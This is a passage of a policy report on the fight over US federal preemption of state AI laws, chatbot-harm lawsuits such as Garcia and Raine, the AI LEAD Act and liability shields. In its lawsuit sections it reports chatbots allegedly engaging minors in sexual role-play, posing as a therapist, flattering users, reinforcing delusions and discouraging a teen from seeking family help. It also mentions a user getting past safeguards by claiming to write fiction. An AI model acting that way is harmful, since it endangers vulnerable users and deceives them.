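Safety advocates wanted to protect a different set of state laws, those on catastrophic risk. In June 2025, while the Senate was still debating the moratorium, New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act and California's was considering SB 53. Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, so a ten-year ban on state enforcement could have left the United States with no binding rules on such risks until 2035. Amodei argued in a New York Times essay that June that the ban was far too blunt, and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. Anthropic already published the kind of safety plan that this standard would require, so it would have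 required little change from the company.

The two groups would have accepted preemption on different terms. Blackburn wanted federal protection for children and privacy, while safety advocates wanted disclosure and testing of frontier models. Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, proposed a deal to safety advocates in which a mandatory federal transparency regime, slightly stronger than the state laws, would preempt some state rules. Leicht endorsed the deal, arguing that safety advocates would do better with the tech right, which understands the technology, than with populists, whose support for safety measures he considered incidental.

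Leicht also noted that the Republican Party had "no AI safety senators". He thinks this explains why Sacks attacked safety advocates more often than he attacked populists, who had powerful friends in the party. The lack of safety senators also suggests that populist Republicans, rather than safety advocates, were decisive in the Senate. Consumer groups, unions, civil rights groups, religious organizations and state attorneys general also opposed the moratorium, and some of them were critical of the safety camp. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of corporate power in AI, complains that fears about future catastrophe have "often eclipsed" the harms that AI already does.

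### The defense bill and the executive order

Congressional Republicans tried again in November 2025 through the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress nearly always passes. That bill can need 60 votes in the Senate, and Bullock calculated that Republicans would have to win over seven Democrats. They did not get preemption into the bill. By then the White House was already preparing another route, an executive order. Broadband Breakfast's *Draft Executive Order Would Tie Non-Deployment Funding to State AI Regulation* (2025) reported that on November 19 the news site Transformer published a leaked draft of the order, which would use broadband money against states with "onerous" AI laws.

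Trump signed the final version on December 11. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), does not directly cancel any state law. A president cannot do that alone, so the order directed several agencies to look for grounds on which courts or regulators could do so.

The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of onerous laws and announce that states with listed laws could not receive BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after states have paid to build networks. States had hoped to spend it on things like training and affordable service. Other departments were to consider whether they could attach similar conditions to their own grants. A state that already had an offending law could keep its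 grant if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce the law during the grant period.

The order also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would displace state ones. It told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides a state law requiring a model to change its "truthful outputs". The order named only one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which dealt with bias in decisions such as hiring, not catastrophic risk. But the FCC standard could displace disclosure laws like SB 53, and the order told the commerce secretary to look for state reporting requirements that might violate the First Amendment.

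### How the states and the courts responded

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on January 9, 2026. By then Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced a bill to block federal funding for the order, and Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, had threatened to sue. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, objected to preemption by the FCC, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

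The broadband threat has so far led to delay. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department missed its March deadline for the notice linking the money to AI laws and still had not issued it in late September. The department had also not told states how they could spend the non-deployment funds, which held up as much as $21 billion. It said it needed time to review public comments, so the AI condition may not be the main cause. The delay affects every state with money left over, including those without an AI law. Two Republican senators, Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, signed a letter asking for the guidance.

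The condition could be challenged in court if the department imposed it. According to Lawfare, the administration bases its theory on clauses in the broadband statute that let officials judge whether a state's plans for the money serve the public interest. In 1987 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, partly because drinking by young drivers affected highway safety. Congress had written that condition into law, but it wrote no AI condition into the broadband program, and the Senate had deleted one five months before Trump signed the order.

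The government's first big court case was against the Colorado law. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued the state on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, as National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains. The department argued that the law forced companies to discriminate by race and sex. xAI argued that the law compelled speech by requiring the company to retrain its chatbot, Grok, to reflect Colorado's idea of fairness. It also argued that the law reached beyond the state's borders by covering any system that affected even one Colorado resident.

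A 2023 Supreme Court decision weighs against the argument about borders. The Court rejected a challenge to a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in tight pens, although most of the farms that had to change were in other states. The speech argument is more serious for disclosure laws, and courts have not settled how it applies to AI. Colorado's legislature acted before the courts did. By July it had repealed the discrimination provision and rewritten the law around decisions with large consequences for consumers, according to Stateline. The suit may have hastened that change, but it did not produce a ruling against state AI laws in general.

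That month the FTC proposed its statement, still using Colorado as the example. The FTC (2026) argued that federal law "impliedly" preempts such a state law to the extent that the two conflict. Arnold & Porter (2026), a law firm, traces the statement to the December order and notes that Colorado had already revised the act. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency could not preempt laws that Congress had left alone. Supreme Court precedent supports the EFF. In a 2009 decision on drug warnings, the Court refused to defer to an FDA statement that federal law overrode state lawsuits.

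In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people. A federal judge was then deciding whether to block the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The filing seemed to conflict with the administration's promises to protect families, and it gave populist Republicans another reason to doubt those promises.

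Some state officials who resist preemption also want Congress to regulate AI. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to pass a comprehensive framework for AI, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

### The March 2026 recommendations and liability

On March 20, 2026, the administration released the legislative proposal that the December order had also called for. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" and create no new federal agency to regulate AI. States could still enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children or consumers, decide where data centers go, and set rules for their own use of AI.

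Two passages of the document concern liability. In the part on protecting children, it advises Congress to avoid vague rules on permissible content and "open-ended liability" that could lead to too many lawsuits. In the part on preemption, it recommends that states not be allowed to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".

The first passage advises Congress on how to write child-safety rules and leaves room for a narrow right to sue. The second could restrict lawsuits more, depending on what "penalize" means. If the word covers only fines, a hacking victim could still seek compensation from a developer that had ignored an obvious weakness in its safeguards. If it also covers damages, the victim could sue only the hacker. Safety advocates worry most about unlawful misuse by third parties, because it includes terrorists using a model to build a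 weapon.

The White House also recommended that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", arguing that development crosses state lines and touches foreign policy and national security. Adopting this recommendation would end the states' frontier safety laws. In their place, the document recommends only that national security agencies have enough expertise to understand frontier models and plan for the dangers, which gives the public little to rely on.

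Blackburn had published her own draft, the "Trump America AI Act", two days earlier. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) found that it mostly followed the administration's priorities but differed on developers' liability. The draft would also repeal Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Blackburn had done more than any other senator to stop the moratorium, but she was now willing to write a national law, though one that would expose technology companies to more lawsuits. The bills that followed in Congress that summer would preempt state laws in exchange for federal duties.

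### The patchwork argument

Moreno stated the main accelerationist claim in May 2025, when he said that "AI doesn't understand state borders." A company trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so it cannot easily build one version for Ohio and another for California. If state rules conflict, it must either follow the strictest rule nationwide or withdraw from some markets. If it follows the strictest rule, California's legislators in effect make policy for Texans, who cannot vote them out. The December order adds that 50 sets of rules would be especially hard on start-ups. Another concern, which Bullock accepts although he opposed the moratorium, is that rules written before legislators understand the technology can become hard to change.

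Most state AI bills never become law, though the number of bills is the usual evidence for a patchwork. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that 38 states had adopted or enacted about 100 AI measures by the middle of 2025, against the more than 1,000 bills that Goodwin counted. Many enacted measures do not address how companies build models. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* cites a Brookings Institution finding that most of the 2025 bills dealt with issues like deepfakes and telling customers when they are talking to a chatbot. The same report named Colorado, California, Utah and Texas among only "a handful" of states with rules for AI companies.

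The frontier safety laws are even better evidence because they bind the largest developers. Three states had enacted one by July 2026, and their requirements are converging. A company that meets the strictest reporting deadline and commissions an audit every year satisfies the main duties in all three states, and OpenAI already covers them with one framework. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that states are creating 50 conflicting regimes, although the Massachusetts proposal shows how a fourth state could diverge.

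Bullock's history weakens the claim that a national technology needs only national rules. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it barred states from controlling "rates, routes, or services" but left alone their laws on lost luggage, airport zoning and pilot licensing. Cities regulated electricity first, states took over from 1907, and Congress took charge of interstate wholesale power only in 1935. In each case Congress preempted a narrow group of laws after it had decided what federal policy should be. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that the Supreme Court does not let Congress forbid states to legislate in a field unless a federal scheme also regulates the private parties in it. Bullock still thinks the federal government should be the main regulator of frontier development, but he objects to removing state laws before Congress has set a federal policy.

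### Small firms, incumbents and investment

Accelerationists also argue that regulation protects the companies it is meant to restrain, because compliance costs are hardest for their small rivals to bear. They see large developers' calls for regulation as requests for the government to keep out competitors.

The best evidence for this comes from Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, 2018) compared funding for young technology companies in the European Union and the United States before and after that date. Relative to the American companies, the European ones had 17.6 percent fewer deals a week, and the average deal raised 39.6 percent less. The comparison assumes that funding in the two places would otherwise have moved together,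 so anything else that lifted American investment in 2018 would make the law look more damaging than it was. The study also covers only the first months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

Later work found that the GDPR hurt small producers and helped large ones. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and estimated that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), studied the outside vendors that websites use for advertising, analytics and similar services. Websites cut their use of these vendors by 15 percent for European visitors just after the law took effect. They were more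 likely to keep the biggest vendors, including those owned by Google, so concentration in that market rose by 17 percent. Most of both changes had faded by the end of 2018, though the law's effect on advertising vendors lasted.

Accelerationists can fairly cite these studies against laws like Colorado's original act, which, like the GDPR, applied to ordinary businesses as well as software makers. A company that used AI to screen job applicants would have needed a risk management policy, an annual impact assessment and an annual review.

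The findings do not apply well to the frontier laws, which place their fullest duties on only the largest developers. A start-up that builds its product on another company's model has no duties under them. The laws put costs on the incumbents and spare most of their challengers, the reverse of what the GDPR did. Small firms could still suffer if large developers raised their prices, or if investors expected legislators to lower the thresholds later. California's law has been in force for less than a year, which is too short for a comparable study of either effect.

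OpenAI's lobbying is mixed evidence on whether safety rules mainly protect incumbents, as accelerationists suspect. AI Now points out that Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, and that about fifteen months later OpenAI was opposing SB 1047, a bill aimed at the largest developers. That opposition is hard to explain if such rules mainly protect incumbents. OpenAI's later support for the narrower Illinois law fits the accelerationists' view better, although a company may also support a law because it expects a worse one.

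### The race with China

Trump made the geopolitical argument when he signed the December order. "There's only going to be one winner here," he said, probably the United States or China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). If advanced AI brings lasting military and economic power, even a delay of a few months could matter. State legislatures don't have to weigh that risk when they vote on safety laws, since the state gets the political credit while the whole country bears the risk of falling behind.

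This argument justifies preemption only if state laws slow American developers enough to matter. The president's remarks at the signing suggest they had not. At least 38 states had AI laws on the books by then, and he said, "right now, we're winning by a lot." The order also credits his administration's policies with bringing in trillions of dollars of investment. None of the three enacted frontier laws requires a company to get state permission before releasing a model. Any delay they cause would come from the time staff spend on reports and audits, and neither the order nor the recommendations estimates that delay.

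Chinese developers also face rules. Since 2023 China has required companies that offer chatbots to the public to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, which is closer to pre-release approval than anything in California. These rules are largely meant to control political content, so they are weak evidence of how much safety testing costs. But they show that a country can require approval before release and remain a serious competitor.

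The argument is also used outside debates over state law. AI Now noted that Google planned to argue in its antitrust case that breaking up the company would harm national security. The officials who warned most about China did not always favor the strictest policies toward it. Leicht, who is broadly sympathetic to the tech right, writes that its members in the administration resisted tighter controls on selling American AI chips to China. He defends a permissive export policy in general because he thinks it gives other countries a share in AI-driven growth and stops China from winning by spreading its own AI abroad. Bannon and other populists want to cut China off from the chips altogether, and many safety advocates also favor tighter controls. Both groups can therefore accept that the United States is in a race with China without agreeing that California should repeal its safety law.

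## Lawsuits over chatbot harms and the bills that treat AI as a product

While federal politicians fought over whether states could regulate AI, families were suing chatbot companies under ordinary state law on negligence and defective products. By October 25, 2026, no court had found such a company liable for a death or an injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen 2026), an app maker's compilation of court records. The cases have still given populists in both parties their best argument for treating AI like any other consumer product. A Senate bill and a discussion draft would write that idea into federal law.

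### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in Florida in 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app on which users chat with fictional personas, and according to the lawsuit he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, told a Senate subcommittee that the chatbot had engaged him in sexual role-play and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025). She said that when he confided suicidal thoughts, it never told him to talk to a person, and that the platform had no way to alert an adult.

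In October 2024, Garcia, a lawyer, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; Google; and Google's parent company, Alphabet. She included Google because, she alleged, its engineers had first built the underlying model and it later helped Character Technologies run the app. She argued that the app was defective, that its makers had been careless and had misled customers, and that they had never warned parents of the danger.

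The companies replied that Character.AI was a service and that product liability law covers only products. They also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. According to AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, Character Technologies told the court that judges had consistently dismissed such suits against media companies, even over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company relied on its users' right to receive speech and did not claim the chatbot's words as its own. Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, saw an advantage for the company in this approach, since calling itself the publisher would have made defamation suits against it easier.

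In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. At this early stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. Conway held that Character.AI was a product for claims arising from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia could therefore sue over the lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not over a character's words alone. Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' speech rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She dismissed Alphabet from the case and also dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

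The part of Conway's ruling that matters most to frontier developers, which sell access to their models to thousands of other businesses, is her decision to keep Google in the case. She allowed Garcia to argue that Google was a "component part manufacturer", like a company whose faulty brakes cause a crash in another company's car. Goldman, a law professor, feared that anyone who licensed a model would become strictly liable for every app built on it, and that large developers would respond by no longer licensing their models. The ruling can be read more narrowly, because Garcia had alleged that Google helped to integrate the model into the app and that its employees had warned in 2021 that people would read too much into a chatbot's words.

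Goldman also thought Conway was plainly wrong about speech. He argued that stringing words together is speech, and that the harder question is whose speech it was. He called her line between an app's design and its content illusory, though it is easier to draw for some features than for others. An age check works the same way whatever the characters talk about, whereas a filter that ends conversations about self-harm depends on their content. Goldman added that the Constitution forbids the government to require age checks online. A month later, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic sites, which weakens his point for an app accused of sexual role-play with minors.

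No higher court reviewed the order. The parties told Conway on January 7, 2026, that they had agreed to settle, and Garcia dropped the case for good on October 15. The terms are not on the public docket. Families in Colorado, New York and Texas settled with the same defendants. Character Technologies had meanwhile filed for bankruptcy, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", and was seeking a buyer. L.A. Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports that Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license some of the company's intellectual property. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* notes that Kentucky and Pennsylvania have also sued the company. A state that wins penalties may have to share the sale proceeds with other creditors.

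### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. According to Orlins in *Objection*, a public defender's newsletter that favors regulation, the family alleges that OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, yet the conversations continued. The family also alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from letting his relatives see his distress, and that two months before he died OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of subjects the model had to refuse.

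The flags could be the most damaging evidence in the case. A plaintiff who claims that a design was defective usually has to show that a safer one was practical. If OpenAI's system had already detected the danger, a safer design might only have needed to respond to it, for example by ending the conversation or alerting a parent.

Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI denied ChatGPT caused Adam's death and blamed his "misuse" of it. The company said that its terms forbade asking for advice about self-harm and that Adam was a minor using ChatGPT without parental consent. It also argued that ChatGPT had referred him to crisis services more than 100 times, that he had evaded its safeguards by saying he was writing a story, and that his suicidal thoughts had begun at age 11. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam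 for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. Early in 2026 a California judge ordered about a dozen such cases, including Raine, to proceed together in San Francisco. All allege that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was defective, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents several of the plaintiffs. Coordination lets one judge settle common disputes over evidence and law, but each family must still prove its own case.

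Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. His estate sued in federal court, and OpenAI wanted that suit to wait for the California cases, one of which his mother's estate had brought. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He ruled only on the overlap between the courts and did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

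States have joined the families in suing. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on October 14 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts. The eight states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and helped users plan violence. They want civil penalties and, in some cases, the deletion of children's data, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. They are suing under consumer protection law, which lets a state win by showing that a company deceived the public, without proving that the product killed a particular person. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August.

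### Product or service, cause and Section 230

Strict liability generally applies to products, while a customer harmed by a service usually has to prove carelessness. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, notes the Raines' argument that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. This is a common test for defective design, as is weighing risk against utility, but it suits a family better because jurors can apply it without calculating what a filter would cost. But in October 2026 OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

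Families may find causation harder to prove than a defect. They must show that the death would probably not have happened without the chatbot's conduct, and that it was a foreseeable result. Courts have often, though not always, treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation from a defendant's negligence. A long history of suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI says Adam Raine had, makes it harder to prove that the death would not have happened otherwise. But it may make foreseeability easier to prove, because a company whose monitoring detects a vulnerable user would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

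Two suits from October 2026 involve very different facts. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, say he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT warned nobody in the 23 days between when he asked it directly about ending his life and when he died. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), the family says police investigators named his long philosophical conversations with the chatbot as a contributing factor. In the other suit, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to stop her medication without a doctor. The medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy and found a low level of the drug in her blood. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* notes that neither finding shows that OpenAI is legally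 responsible.

Social media litigation suggests that jurors can accept this kind of causal claim. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent toward a young woman who said their apps had addicted her and awarded her $6 million. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that Meta agreed in August to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every state and territory. But one verdict does not settle the law, and an Illinois judge had rejected similar claims against the makers of the game Roblox, partly on First Amendment grounds.

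Those companies could also invoke Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most suits over users' posts. This protection doesn't cover anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information, and a language model generates its own sentences. Moody's, which assesses the risks for insurers, says chatbot companies have mostly not raised the defense, probably for that reason.

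Section 230 is harder to apply when a chatbot repeats or summarizes what people have posted online. A chatbot that repeats a false accusation word for word from a forum looks more like a website showing a user's post, while one that summarizes ten posts and adds a claim of its own has clearly contributed something. Hawley tried to settle the question in 2023 with a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230. When he asked the Senate to pass it without a vote that December, Ted Cruz objected.

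### The AI LEAD Act

On September 29, 2025, two weeks after Garcia testified, Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would settle the dispute over products and services by allowing product liability claims against AI developers in federal court. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the sponsors' own summary, gives four grounds:

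- defective design
- failure to warn
- breach of an express warranty
- a product that was unreasonably dangerous or defective when released

A plaintiff could prove a design defect by showing that a reasonable alternative existed or that the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a phrase the bill does not define. In *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the law firm Leake & Andersson adds that a jury could infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened, without evidence of exactly what went wrong. That would help families who cannot examine how a model works. Developers would not have to warn of "open and obvious" risks, but the bill presumes that no risk is obvious to a user under 18.

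The fourth ground is strict liability, which could matter a great deal for chatbots because their answers vary. Suppose a model refers suicidal teenagers to a helpline in 9,999 conversations out of 10,000 and encourages suicide in the other. A court might treat that conversation like a toaster that left the factory with a loose wire, and hold the developer liable however thoroughly it had tested the model.

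Under the bill, individuals, class-action plaintiffs, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue for damages, court orders, civil penalties and legal fees. A business that uses someone else's model would take on a developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It would also be liable in place of a developer that was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, and could then try to recover the money. A toy maker that put a failed start-up's chatbot in a doll could therefore owe everything the start-up would have owed. The bill covers harm to businesses, so companies might also be able to sue over the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into their systems.

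Consumer software agreements often send disputes to private arbitration, forbid class actions or cap damages at a small sum. The bill would bar companies from enforcing clauses that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. A company could still argue, as OpenAI does, that a user's conduct caused the harm.

The bill would also apply to harms that occurred before enactment, as long as the suit is filed afterward. Plaintiffs would have four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, so a family that lost a child in 2025 and learned of the chatbot's role that year could sue until 2029. The bill would not cover suits already on file, like the Raines', and families who have settled have probably given up their claims. Developers can fairly object that the bill changes their liability for decisions they have already made. The Supreme Court has generally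 let Congress do that in civil law if the statute is clear, and negligence law already applied to those decisions.

Unlike the frontier safety laws, the bill has no size threshold and covers almost any software that makes predictions or recommendations, so a small firm's scheduling tool would fall under the same rules as GPT-6. It would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could pass stronger protections. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee, and Congress has not passed it.

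### Blackburn's draft and the European rules

The liability title of Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft, the Trump America AI Act, closely resembles the AI LEAD Act. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, the same "manifestly unreasonable" test, and the same treatment of contract waivers and of businesses that modify a model. Plaintiffs could claim for financial loss, damage to reputation and psychological anguish as well as physical injury.

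Besides allowing those claims, Blackburn's draft would add regulations that Durbin and Hawley leave out. Chatbot companies would owe users a duty of care, enforced by the FTC. A company whose chatbot encouraged a minor to self-harm could face a criminal fine of up to $100,000 per offense. Minors could not use AI companions, and every chatbot user would have to prove their age. The draft would also repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, which would affect Facebook far more than ChatGPT if courts already regard a model's text as the company's own. It would still leave ordinary injury law to the states.

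The European Union has moved further on strict liability but dropped a proposal on fault-based liability. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people who sue for negligence, mainly by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence and presume a link between a company's fault and an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

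The revised Product Liability Directive survived, and member states must write its strict software rules into national law by December 9, 2026. It covers AI as well as other software, and it counts medically recognized psychological harm as injury. A judge can presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and the system is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult. Companies cannot contract out of these rules. Unlike the AI LEAD Act, the directive covers only products that reach the market after its start date, and it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. The directive thus settles whether AI counts as a product, which American courts have left open since Garcia, but judges will still have to decide whether a chatbot's words can make it defective.

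### How the camps line up

Populists lead on this issue because it fits their existing complaint about large technology companies. Garcia told Hawley's subcommittee that the companies design chatbots to hook children because emotional dependence brings market dominance, and she quoted Shazeer's boast that his product would "replace your mom". Her first request to Congress was to protect state product liability and consumer protection law. Many Democrats have long defended the right to sue, while Republicans have usually tried to limit it. The AI LEAD Act borrows from a model law by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that has campaigned to limit lawsuits.

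The attorneys general show the same shift. Seven of the eight who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Their suit was still a much smaller effort than the 2023 litigation against Meta, which 42 attorneys general joined.

Accelerationists recommend lawsuits as an alternative to regulation, but they are less comfortable with these ones. They object first to the cost. Goldman, who belongs to no camp, wrote that plaintiffs' lawyers could "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". The bankruptcy of Character Technologies lends this some support, since the start-up had more than 20 million monthly users and still could not survive as an independent company. But the company also blamed operational problems, and OpenAI has kept growing while facing dozens of private suits.

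The free speech objection has the widest support. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called Conway's ruling a mistake, and two civil-liberties groups with no stake in fast AI development wrote briefs on the same side. EFF (2025) warned that if chatbot output had no First Amendment protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticize the administration. That danger is real, and it is a good reason for courts to call the output speech. Doing so would not end the lawsuits, because the First Amendment allows claims for fraud and defamation, and a rule requiring a company to act on its own warning system can apply regardless of the opinions the chatbot expresses.

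The companies and some of their defenders also stress parental responsibility. Parents buy the phones and can set limits on them, and OpenAI now offers parental controls. But parents can act only on what they know. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if the company had warned her, and Mathias Habib's mother said that she was asleep in the same house while ChatGPT "didn't wake anyone up". If a company knows more about a child's state of mind than the parents do, it is hard to hold the parents solely responsible.

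Safety advocates have different fears, but many support product liability for AI because the same law would cover larger harms. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argued for strict liability, with punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the risk of a disaster too large for any company to pay for. Chatbot cases are also an early example of a problem that worries safety advocates, in which training produces behavior that a model's makers did not want. In April 2025, two weeks after Adam Raine died, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions in training.

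Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose what they knew, but settlements limit that benefit. Garcia settled before a trial could test the evidence about Google. She also told senators that Character Technologies had refused to let her see her son's last messages, calling them trade secrets.

### Evidence of harm to minors

The case files contain the most detailed evidence, since chat logs record what the model wrote and when. But lawyers choose the worst passages for a complaint. OpenAI says the Raines' excerpts need more context, and the fuller logs in that case are under seal. A complaint can show that a chatbot behaved badly in one conversation, but not how often that happens.

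Two child-advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, had adults pose as children on Character.AI for 50 hours in 2025 and counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes. Garcia cited their report to the Senate. The testers were looking for harmful interactions and decided for themselves what counted, so the rate for ordinary users is probably lower. But the test showed that accounts registered to children could easily reach such material.

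Some of the strongest evidence comes from the companies. In August 2025 Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage. That October OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, then more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

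OpenAI's figure measures how many people in distress use ChatGPT, not how many it harms. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. Among 800 million users, that rate would mean roughly 70,000 deaths a year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of those people would have talked to it beforehand. Even a long list of deaths that followed conversations with ChatGPT therefore cannot show that the chatbot raises the risk of suicide. Such a list also doesn't rule out that ChatGPT contributed to particular deaths while helping other people.

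Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, surveyed about 1,000 American teenagers in 2025 and found that 72 percent had tried AI companions and about half used them regularly. A team led by Ryan McBain of the research organization RAND found that 13 percent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked chatbots for mental health advice, and more than nine in ten of those called it helpful. Users' reports that the advice helped are weak evidence that it made them safer, but a rule that led chatbots to refuse every such conversation could also do harm.

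Experiments have so far produced little evidence about children. In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most reported more loneliness and emotional dependence, but participants chose how long to use it, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. The evidence is therefore better on particular failures, such as a company ignoring its own warnings, than on whether chatbots make teenagers as a group less safe. Product liability cases depend on evidence of particular failures, but justifying Blackburn's ban on AI companions for all minors requires evidence of that wider effect.

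## The Illinois bill to shield developers from liability for catastrophes

The chatbot lawsuits concern harm to one person or a few people at a time. SB 3444, which Illinois legislators took up in February 2026, dealt with much larger disasters. It would have freed a frontier developer from liability for a catastrophe involving its model if the company had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, Anthropic opposed it, and it never left committee. The bill matters beyond Illinois because accelerationists often say that lawsuits can substitute for regulation, and that claim is hardest to defend for catastrophes.

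### What the shield would have covered

Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat who chairs the Illinois Senate's subcommittee on AI and social media, filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, on February 4. The bill defines "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model must have caused or "materially enabled" the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

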